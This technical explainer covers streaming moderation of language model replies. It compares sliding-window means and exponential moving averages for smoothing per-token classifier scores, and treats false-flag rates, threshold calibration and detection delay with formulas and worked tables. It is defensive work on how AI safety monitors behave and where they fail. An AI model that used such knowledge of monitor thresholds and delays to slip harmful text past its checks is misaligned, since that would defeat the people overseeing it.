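# Smoothing per-token classifier scores in streaming moderation: window means, exponential averages and detection delay

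## What does a streaming moderator score, and why does noise matter?

Streaming moderation checks a language model's reply while the model is still producing it, and can stop the reply midway. Chat services show text to the reader as it appears, so a checker that waits for the end either holds back the whole reply or detects harm after the reader has seen it. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) call the end-of-reply check full detection and the running check partial detection, and describe full detection as the usual practice at the time.

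A streaming moderator scores the text after each token, often before a sentence is complete, and these scores fluctuate. Many systems therefore average the most recent scores before acting, which prevents some false stops but delays some justified ones.

### From tokens to a flag

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, called internal activations, and uses them to compute which token should come next. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A detailed answer can take a thousand steps or more.

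The moderator gives each new token a score, using only the text up to that point. It can do this by running a second language model alongside the first. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, Qwen3Guard-Stream, in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. They attached a small classification layer to an existing model, so that every token yields probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". The moderator can instead use a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of the model being monitored. That model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an account of the AI company Anthropic's safeguards, estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. A pass through a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about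 8 billion.

In its simplest form a probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z_t = w · h_t + b

Here h_t stands for the activations at token t. The result z_t is the logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns it into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88%, and −4 becomes just under 2%.

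The moderator raises a flag when a token's score reaches a threshold. The flag stops the reply or, in some systems, sends it to a slower, more accurate checker. For single tokens, a threshold on logits is equivalent to a corresponding threshold on probabilities, since the sigmoid preserves the order of scores.

### One crossing ends the reply

Generation stops at the first token whose score reaches the threshold, so there are no later scores to offset it. Because a system cannot take back a decision to stop, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained their classifier partly on the highest score so far instead of the current one.

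So the moderator's decision on a reply depends only on its highest token score. With the threshold at 95%, a reply that has 999 tokens at 1% and one at 97% gets the same treatment as a reply that has every token at 97%. Evaluations score replies in the same way. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026), which studies repetition loops rather than harmful text, and *SingProbe Technical Report* (Sing Team, 2026), which evaluates a safety probe, both use the highest token score as the score of the whole reply. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a reply as unsafe if the guard triggers at any time.

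The maximum is a very poor summary of noisy scores, because one abnormally high score among a thousand sets the maximum but barely changes the mean. The maximum also can only rise or stay the same as the reply gets longer.

Suppose that every token of a harmless reply has the same small chance p of wrongly reaching the threshold, and that the errors are independent of each other. The chance that one token stays below is 1 − p. The chance that all T tokens do is (1 − p)^T, which leaves

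P(false flag somewhere in the reply) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

For small values this is close to T times p. With p at 0.00001, one token in a hundred thousand, a 1,000-token reply has about a 1% chance of a false flag. Other combinations look worse:

| False positive rate per token | 120-token reply | 1,000-token reply | 3,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.0001 | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26% |
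| 0.001 | 11% | 63% | 95% |

If a moderator stops a reply at the first flagged token, a classifier that wrongly flags only one harmless token in a thousand would stop nearly two thirds of harmless 1,000-token replies, assuming its errors are independent.

The formula can also be solved for the per-token rate: to keep false flags to a share q of replies, that rate has to be about q/T. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calculates that for texts of about 120 tokens, a false-flag rate of 1% per document requires roughly 0.0001 per token. Longer texts require a lower rate. The exchanges about chemical and biological weapons in He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, average about 3,000 tokens, so holding false flags to 0.1% of exchanges would allow one error in about three million tokens. De Negri and colleagues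 flagged tokens at random, without a classifier, and a probability of about 0.0001 per token was enough to flag 5% of healthy responses.

A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states what item it counts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) explains that an agent's task offers many occasions for an alarm, so the rate per occasion does not determine the risk of an alarm somewhere in the task. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can get. On its test set, the guard model WildGuard-7B scored 95.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms, when it judged complete replies. That score doesn't show how often the model would flag a safe reply during streaming. When it judged the same kind of material sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe replies at some point. Repeated checks explain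 only part of this, since WildGuard's developers built it for finished text and a partial reply can look more harmful than the complete one.

### Real errors come in clumps

Errors in neighbouring tokens' scores are not independent, because the tokens share almost all of their context. A score that is too high at one token tends to be too high at the next. On clean text, Itkin measured a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring scores and a correlation time of about 22 tokens. His scores come from a recurrent network, which carries information from token to token, so a plain probe's scores may be less correlated.

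One benefit of clumping is that the false crossings fall in fewer replies. For a fixed false-crossing rate p per token, the chance of a false flag in a reply of T tokens is at least p, when all the tokens err together, and at most T times p, however the errors are correlated. At p = 0.00001 and 1,000 tokens, the range is 0.001% to 1%. The formula gives a figure near the top of that range.

Clumping makes averaging less effective, though, because averaging relies on errors cancelling, and clumped errors tend to have the same sign. The mean of 16 independent errors has a quarter of a single error's spread. If the correlation between adjacent errors is 0.94 and fades geometrically with distance, the mean of 16 still has about 86% of a single error's spread.

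The value of p also changes during a reply. De Negri and colleagues found that their probes flagged a larger share of tokens as a harmless response got longer. Long replies therefore risk more false flags, both because they have more tokens and because each later token is more likely to be flagged.

### Calibration

Developers calibrate the threshold by counting, because p is unknown and shifts. They run the moderator over a set of harmless exchanges, record the highest score in each, and pick the lowest threshold that flags no more than a chosen share. With 10,000 exchanges and a limit of 0.1%, ten may be flagged, so the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest maximum. Counting whole exchanges already accounts for correlation and length. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers this way to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.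 *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared several statistical frameworks for monitoring and found that a single fixed, calibrated threshold was simple and effective.

The choice of threshold matters a lot in practice. Sharma and colleagues tuned an early prototype for robustness against attack, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. That version also covered different topics and was trained on more harmless text, so the new thresholds explain only part of the drop.

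A small false-flag budget requires a lot of harmless data. At 0.1%, a thousand harmless exchanges allow only one false flag, and Gao found that 23 independent harmless examples could not support even a 10% budget. The false-flag rate also holds only for traffic like the calibration set. With a budget of 5% of healthy responses, De Negri and colleagues' probes flagged 4.5% to 5.6% of new healthy responses from familiar sources, but under 1% of those from held-out sources. On a service popular with virologists, the rate might instead exceed the budget.

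When the threshold is calibrated to flag a fixed share of harmless exchanges, noisier scores raise the threshold instead of the share flagged. If the errors follow a bell curve, a moderator that checks each reply once can hold false flags to 1% of harmless replies with a threshold 2.3 standard deviations above the average harmless score. A moderator that makes a thousand independent checks per reply needs a threshold 4.3 standard deviations above that average. With the higher threshold, the moderator misses some harmful text and flags some of it late.

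*Run One, Get Two* (2026) measured detection delay, the number of tokens between the start of the unsafe text and the flag, on 813 unsafe replies. Tightening the false-alarm budget from 5% to 1% raised the median delay from 7 to 17 tokens for Qwen3Guard-Stream, from 7 to 12 for SingProbe, and from 5 to 8.3 for the paper's own system. A stricter threshold delays detection by itself, apart from any effect of averaging.

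### Labels for exchanges, predictions for tokens

Some of the error in token scores comes from training. Developers usually know that an exchange (the user's prompt together with the reply) is harmful, but seldom know which token made it so. Cunningham et al. and He et al. both train on such exchange-level labels, while the moderator has to produce a verdict at every token.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two exchanges that share a harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. A plain training procedure compares the prediction at every token with the label of the whole exchange, so the shared opening counts as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The classifier's best prediction throughout the opening is therefore 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. This gives harmless text a logit of 0, far closer to the threshold than it should be, so a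 modest fluctuation can push the score over the threshold.

Labels for single tokens would avoid this, and some teams have made them. Li and colleagues built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and replies with token-level annotations. Zhao and colleagues generated their labels automatically. They had several models continue an unsafe reply from each of its tokens, and marked a token as suspect if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. A judge model then assessed only the text up to that token. They labelled the first token to fail both tests, and every token after it, as unsafe.

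Human readers cannot easily check such boundaries. Zhao and colleagues report low agreement between annotators at the level of tokens, so for their test set they asked for the earliest unsafe *sentence*. The onset, the token at which a text becomes harmful, is therefore uncertain by some part of a sentence. Because the delays in *Run One, Get Two* come from this test set, a difference between 5 and 7 tokens deserves little weight, but one between 7 and 17 is harder to dismiss.

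### Spikes and systematic errors

Whether averaging helps depends on what the errors look like. Suppose every token in a cooking recipe has a logit near −5, except for one odd ingredient name that gets +4. With a threshold of 2, that one token stops the recipe. The mean over 16 tokens that include it is about −4.4, well below the threshold. Developers worry about such spikes. Cunningham and colleagues give them as the reason for averaging, and Zhao and colleagues require two unsafe tokens in a row before Qwen3Guard-Stream flags anything.

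A harmless lecture on infectious disease that names a dangerous pathogen every few words might get logits near +3 throughout. The mean would be about +3 over 16 tokens or 160. Averaging can't correct this error, because the moderator makes it at every token.

He et al. call token logits "often noisy", but they focus mainly on this second situation. Sensitive technical terms set off false alarms in benign expert discussion, even when the probes were trained with plenty of harmless text from the same field and a 16-token averaging window. Such errors need better training data or a different training objective.

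Averaging suppresses spikes, but it also delays the detection of real harm. At the first harmful token, real harm looks exactly like a spike because the average combines one high score with many low ones from the harmless text before it. The average reaches the threshold only as more high scores displace the low ones. Averaged scores also fluctuate less on harmless traffic, so calibration can set a lower threshold, which reduces the delay. How many tokens of delay does averaging add?

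## How do the two averages work, and how do they differ?

Detection delay depends on how many past tokens the average covers and how much weight each has. NIST's *What are Moving Average or Smoothing Techniques?*, a page from the US standards agency's engineering handbook, divides smoothing methods into averaging and exponential methods. Streaming moderators use the sliding-window mean from the first group and the exponential moving average (EMA) from the second. Developers can set the two to remove the same amount of independent noise, but a single odd token still moves the EMA almost twice as far as the window mean when the window length M is 16 or more.

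### The sliding-window mean

The sliding-window mean at token t is the sum of the last M scores, divided by M:

m_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

A window mean gives each of the last M scores a weight of 1/M and older scores no weight. With M = 1, the average is the raw score. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes on logits averaged this way, with M = 16.

A program doesn't have to add up all M scores at every token. It can keep a running total, add the newest score and subtract the one that has just left the window:

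```
buffer = empty queue
total = 0
for each new score z:
    add z to the buffer
    total = total + z
    if the buffer holds more than M scores:
        total = total − oldest score
        remove the oldest score from the buffer
    if the buffer holds M scores and total / M ≥ threshold:
        flag
```

The program needs the buffer because it has to subtract each score again M tokens later.

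### The exponential moving average

The EMA mixes the newest score with the previous average:

s_t = α·z_t + (1 − α)·s_(t−1)

The smoothing factor α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.4, a previous average of −4 and a new score of 12, the new average is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × (−4) = 2.4. If the next score is −4 again, the average falls to 0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × 2.4 = −0.16. The program is shorter:

```
s = starting value
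for each new score z:
    s = α·z + (1 − α)·s
    if s ≥ threshold:
        flag
```

No old scores appear in the code, but they still count. Replacing s_(t−1) with its own formula, then s_(t−2) with its formula, and so on back to the start gives

s_t = α·z_t + α(1−α)·z_(t−1) + α(1−α)²·z_(t−2) + … + (1−α)^t·s_0

In an exponential average, the weights shrink by the same factor with each token back and never reach zero. With α = 0.118, the newest score has a weight of 11.8%, the one before it 10.4%, and the one sixteen tokens back 1.6%.

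Cunningham and colleagues switch to an EMA when the probe is in use because it stores only one number, while the window mean needs a buffer of M scores. At four bytes per score, a 16-token buffer takes 64 bytes for each reply in progress and the EMA takes 4. For ten thousand simultaneous replies, the EMA saves 600 kilobytes. That is very little for a server that runs a large language model, so the practical gain is probably simpler bookkeeping from one token to the next.

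### Converting M into α

A larger M and a smaller α both smooth the scores more, so it should be possible to convert one into the other. One way is to compare how much noise each average removes.

Suppose that every score is a true value plus a random error, that the errors are independent, and that they all have variance σ² (the average squared error; its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread). Multiplying an error by a weight w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent errors add up. The window contains M errors, each with weight 1/M, so its variance is

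M × σ²/M² = σ²/M

For the EMA, call the variance V. The newest error contributes α²σ² and the previous average contributes (1−α)²V. Once the EMA has run for a while, V no longer changes from token to token, so

V = α²σ² + (1−α)²V, which gives V = σ² · α/(2 − α)

*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of university lecture notes, reaches the same result by summing the squares of all the weights. Setting α/(2 − α) equal to 1/M and solving for α gives the conversion:

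α = 2/(M + 1)

For M = 16 this is 2/17, or about 0.118.

The same α also gives both averages the same mean age, which is the weighted average number of tokens since each score arrived. In the window, the ages run from 0 to M − 1 with equal weight, so their mean is (M − 1)/2. In the EMA, the newest score has age 0 and weight α, while the previous average, now one token older, has weight 1 − α. The mean age A therefore satisfies A = (1 − α)(A + 1), which gives A = (1 − α)/α. Substituting α = 2/(M + 1) gives (M − 1)/2 again, or 7.5 tokens for M = 16.

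Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, derives this conversion from age alone. Nau's averages predict the next value, so each age is one step higher, at (M + 1)/2 for the window and 1/α for the EMA. Setting these ages equal matches a 9-term window to α = 0.2.

| M | Matching α | Remaining spread, independent noise | Mean age in tokens | Weight of newest score, window | Weight of newest score, EMA |
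|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.400 | 50% | 1.5 | 25% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.222 | 35% | 3.5 | 12.5% | 22.2% |
| 16 | 0.118 | 25% | 7.5 | 6.3% | 11.8% |
| 32 | 0.061 | 18% | 15.5 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| 64 | 0.031 | 12.5% | 31.5 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

Smoothing gets expensive quickly. Halving the spread takes four times as many tokens, and the mean age grows about fourfold with them.

Equal variance also doesn't guarantee equal numbers of false flags. *EWMACHART Statement*, from the documentation of the statistics software SAS, notes that control charts built on the two averages have identical limits when the parameters match. Those limits depend only on the variance, but a reply gets a false flag if its *highest* average reaches the threshold, so how quickly the average changes also matters. Two neighbouring window means share M − 1 of their M scores, so their correlation is 1 − 1/M, or 0.94 for M = 16.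 For the matching EMA the correlation is 1 − α, or 0.88. The EMA therefore changes more from one token to the next and tends to rise above a high threshold more often in a long reply. With the same threshold, it would flag somewhat more harmless replies even if the noise were well behaved.

### What a single spike does

The two averages differ more in how they weight an isolated spike, as the last two columns of the table show. The spike enters the window mean with weight 1/M and the EMA with weight 2/(M + 1). The EMA's weight is larger by a factor of 2M/(M + 1), which is 1.6 for M = 4 and close to 2 for long averages.

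Take a harmless reply in which every token has a logit of −4, except for one token at 12. The spike is 16 above its surroundings, so the window mean jumps by 16/M and the EMA by 16α:

| Tokens after the spike | Window, M = 4 | EMA, α = 0.4 | Window, M = 16 | EMA, α = 0.118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.4 | −3 | −2.1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −3 | −2.3 |
| 3 | 0 | −2.6 | −3 | −2.7 |
| 4 | −4 | −3.2 | −3 | −2.9 |
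| 8 | −4 | −3.9 | −3 | −3.3 |
| 16 | −4 | −4.0 | −4 | −3.7 |

With a threshold of 2, the short EMA flags this reply and the short window doesn't, although both leave the same amount of independent noise. At M = 16, neither average gets close to the threshold. The EMA peaks immediately and then fades, while the window stays at its peak for M tokens and then drops back in one step. Only the height of the peak matters for a moderator that stops at the first crossing.

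The two averages still differ when the spike is a few tokens wide, as it may be when a chemical's name takes several tokens. Four consecutive tokens scoring 12 raise the 16-token window mean to 0, which is below the threshold of 2. The matching EMA gives its four newest tokens 39% of the total weight, so it rises to 2.3 and crosses the threshold.

A developer who worries mainly about spikes could instead match the averages on spike weight by setting α = 1/M, which is 0.0625 for M = 16. The EMA then has the noise reduction and mean age of a 31-token window. That mean age is 15 tokens, twice that of the 16-token window, so no α matches the 16-token window on both spike weight and mean age.

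Nau also observes that the EMA is more sensitive to sudden outliers than the window mean, but still prefers it. When an extreme old value leaves the window, its weight falls from 1/M to zero in one step, so the window mean jumps even though nothing unusual has just arrived. Nau considers this worse, on the whole, than overreacting to the newest value. On an example series of 99 values, the EMA forecasts had typical errors 3% to 10% smaller than those of windows with the same or nearly the same mean age.

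This preference doesn't carry over directly to moderation, because a forecaster loses from errors in both directions, while only an upward error can cause a false flag. The average falls when a high spike leaves the window, so the jump causes trouble only when an unusually low score leaves. If a token at −20 drops out of a 16-token window and an ordinary −4 comes in, the mean rises by 1, and an average already near the threshold could cross it at an ordinary token. Whether that happens more often than upward spikes depends on the classifier, and a developer can find out by comparing the highest values each average reaches on harmless traffic.

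### Correlated errors

All the figures for noise so far assume independent errors, and errors in neighbouring token scores are not independent. Suppose that the correlation between adjacent errors is ρ and that it fades geometrically, so that errors k tokens apart have correlation ρ^k. In a window of M tokens there are M − k pairs at distance k, and each pair adds its correlation to the variance twice. The remaining share of the variance is

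window: (1/M) · [1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/M)·ρ^k], with k running from 1 to M − 1

For the EMA, the new error is now correlated with the previous average, which adds a term to the equation for V. Solving it gives

EMA: α/(2 − α) · [1 + ρ(1−α)] / [1 − ρ(1−α)]

In both formulas, the factor in front is the result for independent noise, and the second factor is how much correlation multiplies it. With ρ = 0.9 and M = 16, this second factor is 9.83 for the window and 8.71 for the EMA. Dividing by 16 leaves 0.61 and 0.54 of the original variance, compared with 0.06 for independent noise. The window therefore reduces the standard deviation by 22% and the EMA by 26%. If the noise were independent, both would reduce it by 75%.

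| Share of variance remaining | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window, M = 4 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| EMA, α = 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Window, M = 16 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| EMA, α = 0.118 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Window, M = 64 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| EMA, α = 0.031 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

At ρ = 0.9, a 64-token window removes about as much noise as a 4-token window would if the errors were independent, and a short average removes hardly any. Itkin measured a correlation of 0.94, which left the 16-token window mean with 86% of the original spread. At that correlation, the matching EMA would keep 82%.

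The EMA does slightly better here because it puts about 13% of its weight on scores more than sixteen tokens old, whose errors are less correlated with those of the newest scores. On spiky scores, its heavier weight on the newest token can easily outweigh this advantage.

Some errors are shared by all the tokens in a reply, however far apart, and averaging doesn't reduce them. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990), a paper on industrial quality control, describes chemical processes whose variation has a short-term part and a part shared by all samples taken at the same time. Taking more samples reduces only the short-term part. A classifier's errors can have the same structure. If a reply's topic shifts all its logits by an amount with variance 1, and each token adds independent noise with variance 4, a single score has variance 5. The mean of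 16 scores has variance 1 + 4/16 = 1.25, and the variance stays above 1 however long the window is.

Averaging also relies on old scores still being useful, which they may not be. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes an example outside moderation, a verifier that predicts whether a model's intermediate answers are correct while the model is still working. The paper calls averaging logits inappropriate there because later logits carry more information and earlier ones might disrupt the current prediction. A moderator's later scores are also based on more text than its earlier ones. The difference is probably slight over 16 tokens of a long exchange, but near the beginning, or just after a sentence that changes the meaning of everything before it, the newest score may deserve far more weight than the 1/16 that a 16-token mean gives it.

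### The first tokens

Neither formula settles what to do when there aren't yet enough scores to average.

With a window, the moderator can wait until M scores have arrived before computing an average. This keeps the noise constant, but the moderator can't flag anything during the first M − 1 tokens, and a text shorter than M tokens gets no average. Cunningham and colleagues follow this rule in training by leaving the positions before the sixteenth token out of the calculation. For exchanges shorter than 16 tokens, they average over the available tokens and make a single prediction.

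The alternative is a partial window, which averages the scores so far until there are M of them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) defines smoothing this way for the probes it compares, in both training and evaluation. The moderator can then flag from the first token, but the first average is a single score, so it gives no protection against spikes. If the other logits are −4 and the threshold is 2, a spike of 12 causes a false flag at token 1, where the average is 12, or at token 2, where it is 4, but not at token 3, where it is 1.3.

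How much a partial window matters depends on where scoring starts. The probes that Alfano and colleagues compare read the user's prompt as well as the reply, so in those that use smoothing, the partial window affects the start of the conversation. The window is usually full by the time the model replies, though at first it holds scores from the prompt. If the moderator scores only the reply, the partial window affects the reply's opening words.

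The EMA needs a starting value s_0. Programmers often initialise variables to zero, which means "certainly harmless" if the scores are probabilities but a 50% probability of harm if they are logits. If every token in a reply has a logit of −4, an EMA that starts at 0 with α = 0.118 is still at −2.5 after eight tokens.

Another common choice is to set the first average equal to the first score. This gives the first score too much influence, because it has a larger weight than the newest score until the nineteenth token.

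The lecture notes on control charts recommend starting at the target value, which is the level the process should have, or at the mean of some preliminary data. For a moderator, that would be the typical score of harmless text. The following table compares the start-up rules for a spike of 12 at the very first token, followed by scores of −4, with M = 16 or α = 0.118:

| Start-up rule | Average at token 1 | Average at token 16 |
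|---|---|---|
| Window, wait for M scores | none | −3.0 |
| Partial window | 12 | −3.0 |
| EMA, start at 0 | 1.4 | −3.2 |
| EMA, start at the first score | 12 | −1.6 |
| EMA, start at −4 | −2.1 | −3.7 |

Starting the exponential average at the typical harmless score gives the best protection against an early spike. The drawback is that the average varies unusually little at first. After t tokens, its variance is a fraction 1 − (1−α)^(2t) of the long-run value. With α = 0.118, that is 22% at the first token and 98% at the sixteenth. Lucas and Saccucci point out that an exponential average with a small α and a fixed threshold is insensitive to problems present from the start.

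Their remedy is to give the average a head start by setting its initial value halfway between the target and the limit. In one simulated series that was off target from the first observation, with α = 0.25, the head start brought the alarm forward from the sixth observation to the third. If the process is on target, the average drifts back to its usual level and the head start soon has little effect. A moderation system could use the same method when harm is likely early in a reply, for instance after a suspicious prompt, but it would have less protection against early spikes.

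### Averaging logits or averaging probabilities

A single token's logit and probability are interchangeable, but averaging logits and then applying the sigmoid generally gives a different result from averaging probabilities. Cunningham et al. and Alfano et al. both average the logits and then apply the sigmoid.

In the reply with logits of −4 and one spike of 12, the ordinary tokens have a probability of 1.8% and the spike has 99.999%. At the token where the spike arrives, the two procedures give:

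| Average | Mean logit | Mean logit as a probability | Mean of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window, M = 4 | 0 | 50% | 26% |
| EMA, α = 0.4 | 2.4 | 92% | 41% |
| Window, M = 16 | −3.0 | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| EMA, α = 0.118 | −2.1 | 10.7% | 13.4% |

With little smoothing, averaging logits gives the spike more influence. With more smoothing the order reverses, because the many strongly negative logits outweigh it.

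A probability can't exceed 1, so a single token can add at most 1/M to a window mean of probabilities, however extreme its logit. To bring a 16-token window to 50%, eight tokens have to score close to 100%. Logits have no upper limit, so a mean of logits depends much more on the size of a spike. If the spike in the 4-token window were 5 instead of 12, the mean logit would correspond to 15% instead of 50%, while the mean probability would stay at 26%. Averaging probabilities is therefore safer for a classifier that occasionally produces extremely high logits.

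But the same ceiling discards information. Logits of −4 and −12 both indicate almost certainly harmless text, and they convert to nearly the same probability. Suppose half the tokens in a window have a mildly suspicious logit of 1. If the other half are at −2, the mean logit is −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 38%. If they are at −12, the mean logit is −5.5, or 0.4%. The mean probability barely separates the two passages, at 43% and 37%. Averaging logits therefore makes better use of strong evidence of harmlessness when the classifier's confidence is justified, but a few overconfident negative scores can mask text that should be flagged.

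For a linear probe, the mean logit equals the score the probe would give to the averaged activations, because each logit is w · h_t + b and their mean is therefore w · (mean of the h_t) + b. This holds for the window mean and, once the starting value has faded, for the EMA. It does not hold if probabilities are averaged instead of logits.

A threshold calibrated for averaged logits doesn't work for averaged probabilities, and vice versa. With a threshold of 88%, which corresponds to a logit of 2, the short EMA flags the example if it averages logits but reaches less than half the threshold if it averages probabilities.

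## How does the smoothing parameter set the delay before a flag?

With a fixed threshold, the detection delay grows in proportion to the window length M. If the developer lowers the threshold as far as the reduced noise allows, the delay grows only with the square root of M. A short window can then give a shorter delay than no smoothing.

The delays calculated here are illustrations with chosen values, not measurements of any classifier.

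### A sudden onset without noise

Suppose that harmless tokens have an average logit a, harmful tokens have a higher average b, and the text switches from one to the other at onset. Leave out the noise for now. The average starts at a and has to climb to the threshold h. The share of the climb from a to b that it must complete is

f = (h − a)/(b − a)

After k harmful tokens, a window of M tokens holds k scores of b and M − k scores of a. Its mean has completed k/M of the climb, so it reaches the threshold when k/M is at least f:

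window delay = M · f, rounded up

In the EMA, each new token multiplies the remaining distance to b by 1 − α. After k harmful tokens that distance is (1 − α)^k of the full climb, and the average reaches the threshold when (1 − α)^k is at most 1 − f. Taking logarithms gives

EMA delay = ln(1 − f)/ln(1 − α), rounded up

Both formulas count the onset token as 1, so a noise-free score without smoothing has a delay of one token.

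The table below gives the delays in tokens for a = −4, b = 4, M = 16 and the matching α = 2/17. The last column instead uses α = 0.1, which He and colleagues chose to compare their probes token by token.

| Threshold | f | Window, M = 16 | EMA, α = 2/17 | EMA, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 3.6 | 0.95 | 16 | 24 | 29 |

The model assumes that harm begins partway through a reply, after enough harmless text to fill the window. That seems to be the usual case. *Kelp* (2025), which describes a streaming safeguard, used a language model to find the first harmful word in each harmful reply. That word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of the replies.

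### Fast start, slow finish

The EMA is faster than the window at a threshold of 0 and slower at 3.6, because the two averages climb along different curves:

| Harmful tokens so far | Window mean | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The window mean rises in a straight line and stops rising after M tokens, as Stanley (2010) shows in a guide to fault detection. Each new harmful score replaces a harmless one, so every token adds the same 0.5.

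The EMA moves a fixed share of the remaining distance to the current token's score at each step. The first harmful token raises it by 0.94 and the sixteenth by only 0.14. Koblenski (2015), in a programming tutorial, notes that an exponential average responds sharply at first, then more and more slowly, and in theory never reaches the new value.

When the threshold is low, the EMA takes about f/α tokens to flag, roughly half as many as the window, because it gives the newest score almost twice the weight. As the threshold approaches b, the EMA's delay grows without limit, while the window's delay never exceeds M tokens. For M = 16, the two delays are equal at f ≈ 0.8, a threshold of about 2.4.

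### Recalibrating the threshold

With a fixed threshold of 2, windows of 4, 16 and 64 tokens have delays of 3, 12 and 48 tokens. These figures exaggerate the delay that smoothing adds, because they compare moderators with very different false positive rates.

If independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 is added to every logit, an unsmoothed score with a threshold of 2 flags 0.8% of harmless tokens, which would stop almost every harmless 1,000-token reply. At the same threshold, the mean of four scores flags fewer than one harmless token in a million. A developer who switched from the unsmoothed score to the four-score mean and kept the threshold at 2 would accept a long delay to get a false positive rate far lower than necessary.

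A fair comparison of smoothing parameters holds the false positive rate constant. Here the rate is 0.00001 per token, which would flag about 1% of harmless 1,000-token replies without smoothing. If harmless scores are normally distributed, this rate puts the threshold 4.26 standard deviations above their mean.

Without smoothing, the threshold is −4 + 4.26 × 2.5 = 6.66, well above the harmful mean of 4. The moderator therefore flags a harmful token only if its error is large and positive. Each harmful token has a 14% chance of that, so the mean wait is 1/0.14, or about 7 tokens.

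With a window of M tokens, the standard deviation of the average falls to 2.5/√M, which lowers the threshold. The matching EMA has the same standard deviation and therefore the same threshold.

| M | Standard deviation of the average | Threshold | Delay, window | Delay, matching EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 2.50 | 6.66 | 7 (mean wait) | 7 (mean wait) |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 3 | 3 |
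| 16 | 0.63 | −1.33 | 6 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.31 | −2.67 | 11 | 6 |

The four-token window more than halves the delay. Longer windows reduce it less, and at M = 64 the delay is longer than with no smoothing.

The square-root growth follows directly from the delay formula. Write σ for the noise in a single score and c for the number of standard deviations that the false positive rate requires, here 4.26. The threshold sits c·σ/√M above the harmless mean, so

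f = c·σ / (√M · (b − a))

and the delay is

M · f = √M · c·σ/(b − a)

In this example c·σ/(b − a) is 1.33, so the delay is 1.33·√M, rounded up. Making the window four times as long doubles the delay.

This formula holds only if f is at most 1, which requires M to be at least (c·σ/(b − a))², or 1.8 here. If f is above 1, a window full of harmful tokens with average scores stays below the threshold. Windows of two or three tokens have a mean delay of about 3 tokens, similar to the window of four.

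Recalibrating the threshold also favours the EMA. Longer averages have lower thresholds, and the EMA reaches a low threshold sooner than the window mean because it rises fastest at the start. At M = 64, the EMA's delay is 6 tokens and the window mean's is 11.

### How far to trust these figures

The table omits the noise that remains in the average during the climb. This makes little difference for the window, where including the noise gives mean delays of about 3.2, 5.8 and 11.2 tokens for M = 4, 16 and 64.

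*Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (Wu and Siegmund, 2022) derives delay formulas for the same model, a sudden jump with independent bell-curve noise. Its window formula is identical. Its EMA formula replaces ln(1 − α) with −α, which is nearly the same when α is small, and adds a small correction for noise. At a threshold of 2 and M = 16, the EMA formula gives 12.2 tokens, while the noise-free formula gives 11.1 before rounding.

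With a window mean, the delay has a standard deviation of √M·σ/(b − a), or 1.25 tokens for M = 16. Without smoothing, the standard deviation is 6.5 tokens, and one delay in ten is longer than 15 tokens. Smoothing therefore also makes the delay more predictable, which helps developers limit how much harmful text a reader can see.

Fixing the false positive rate per *token* is a simplification, since users experience false flags per reply and the false crossings of an average clump together. By Wu and Siegmund's approximations, the window would flag about 0.5% of harmless 1,000-token replies at the M = 16 threshold and the EMA about 0.7%, compared with 1% for unsmoothed scores. A developer who allowed 1% for all three could lower the window's threshold by another 0.11 and the EMA's by another 0.06, but the delays would still round up to 6 tokens for the window and 4 for the EMA.

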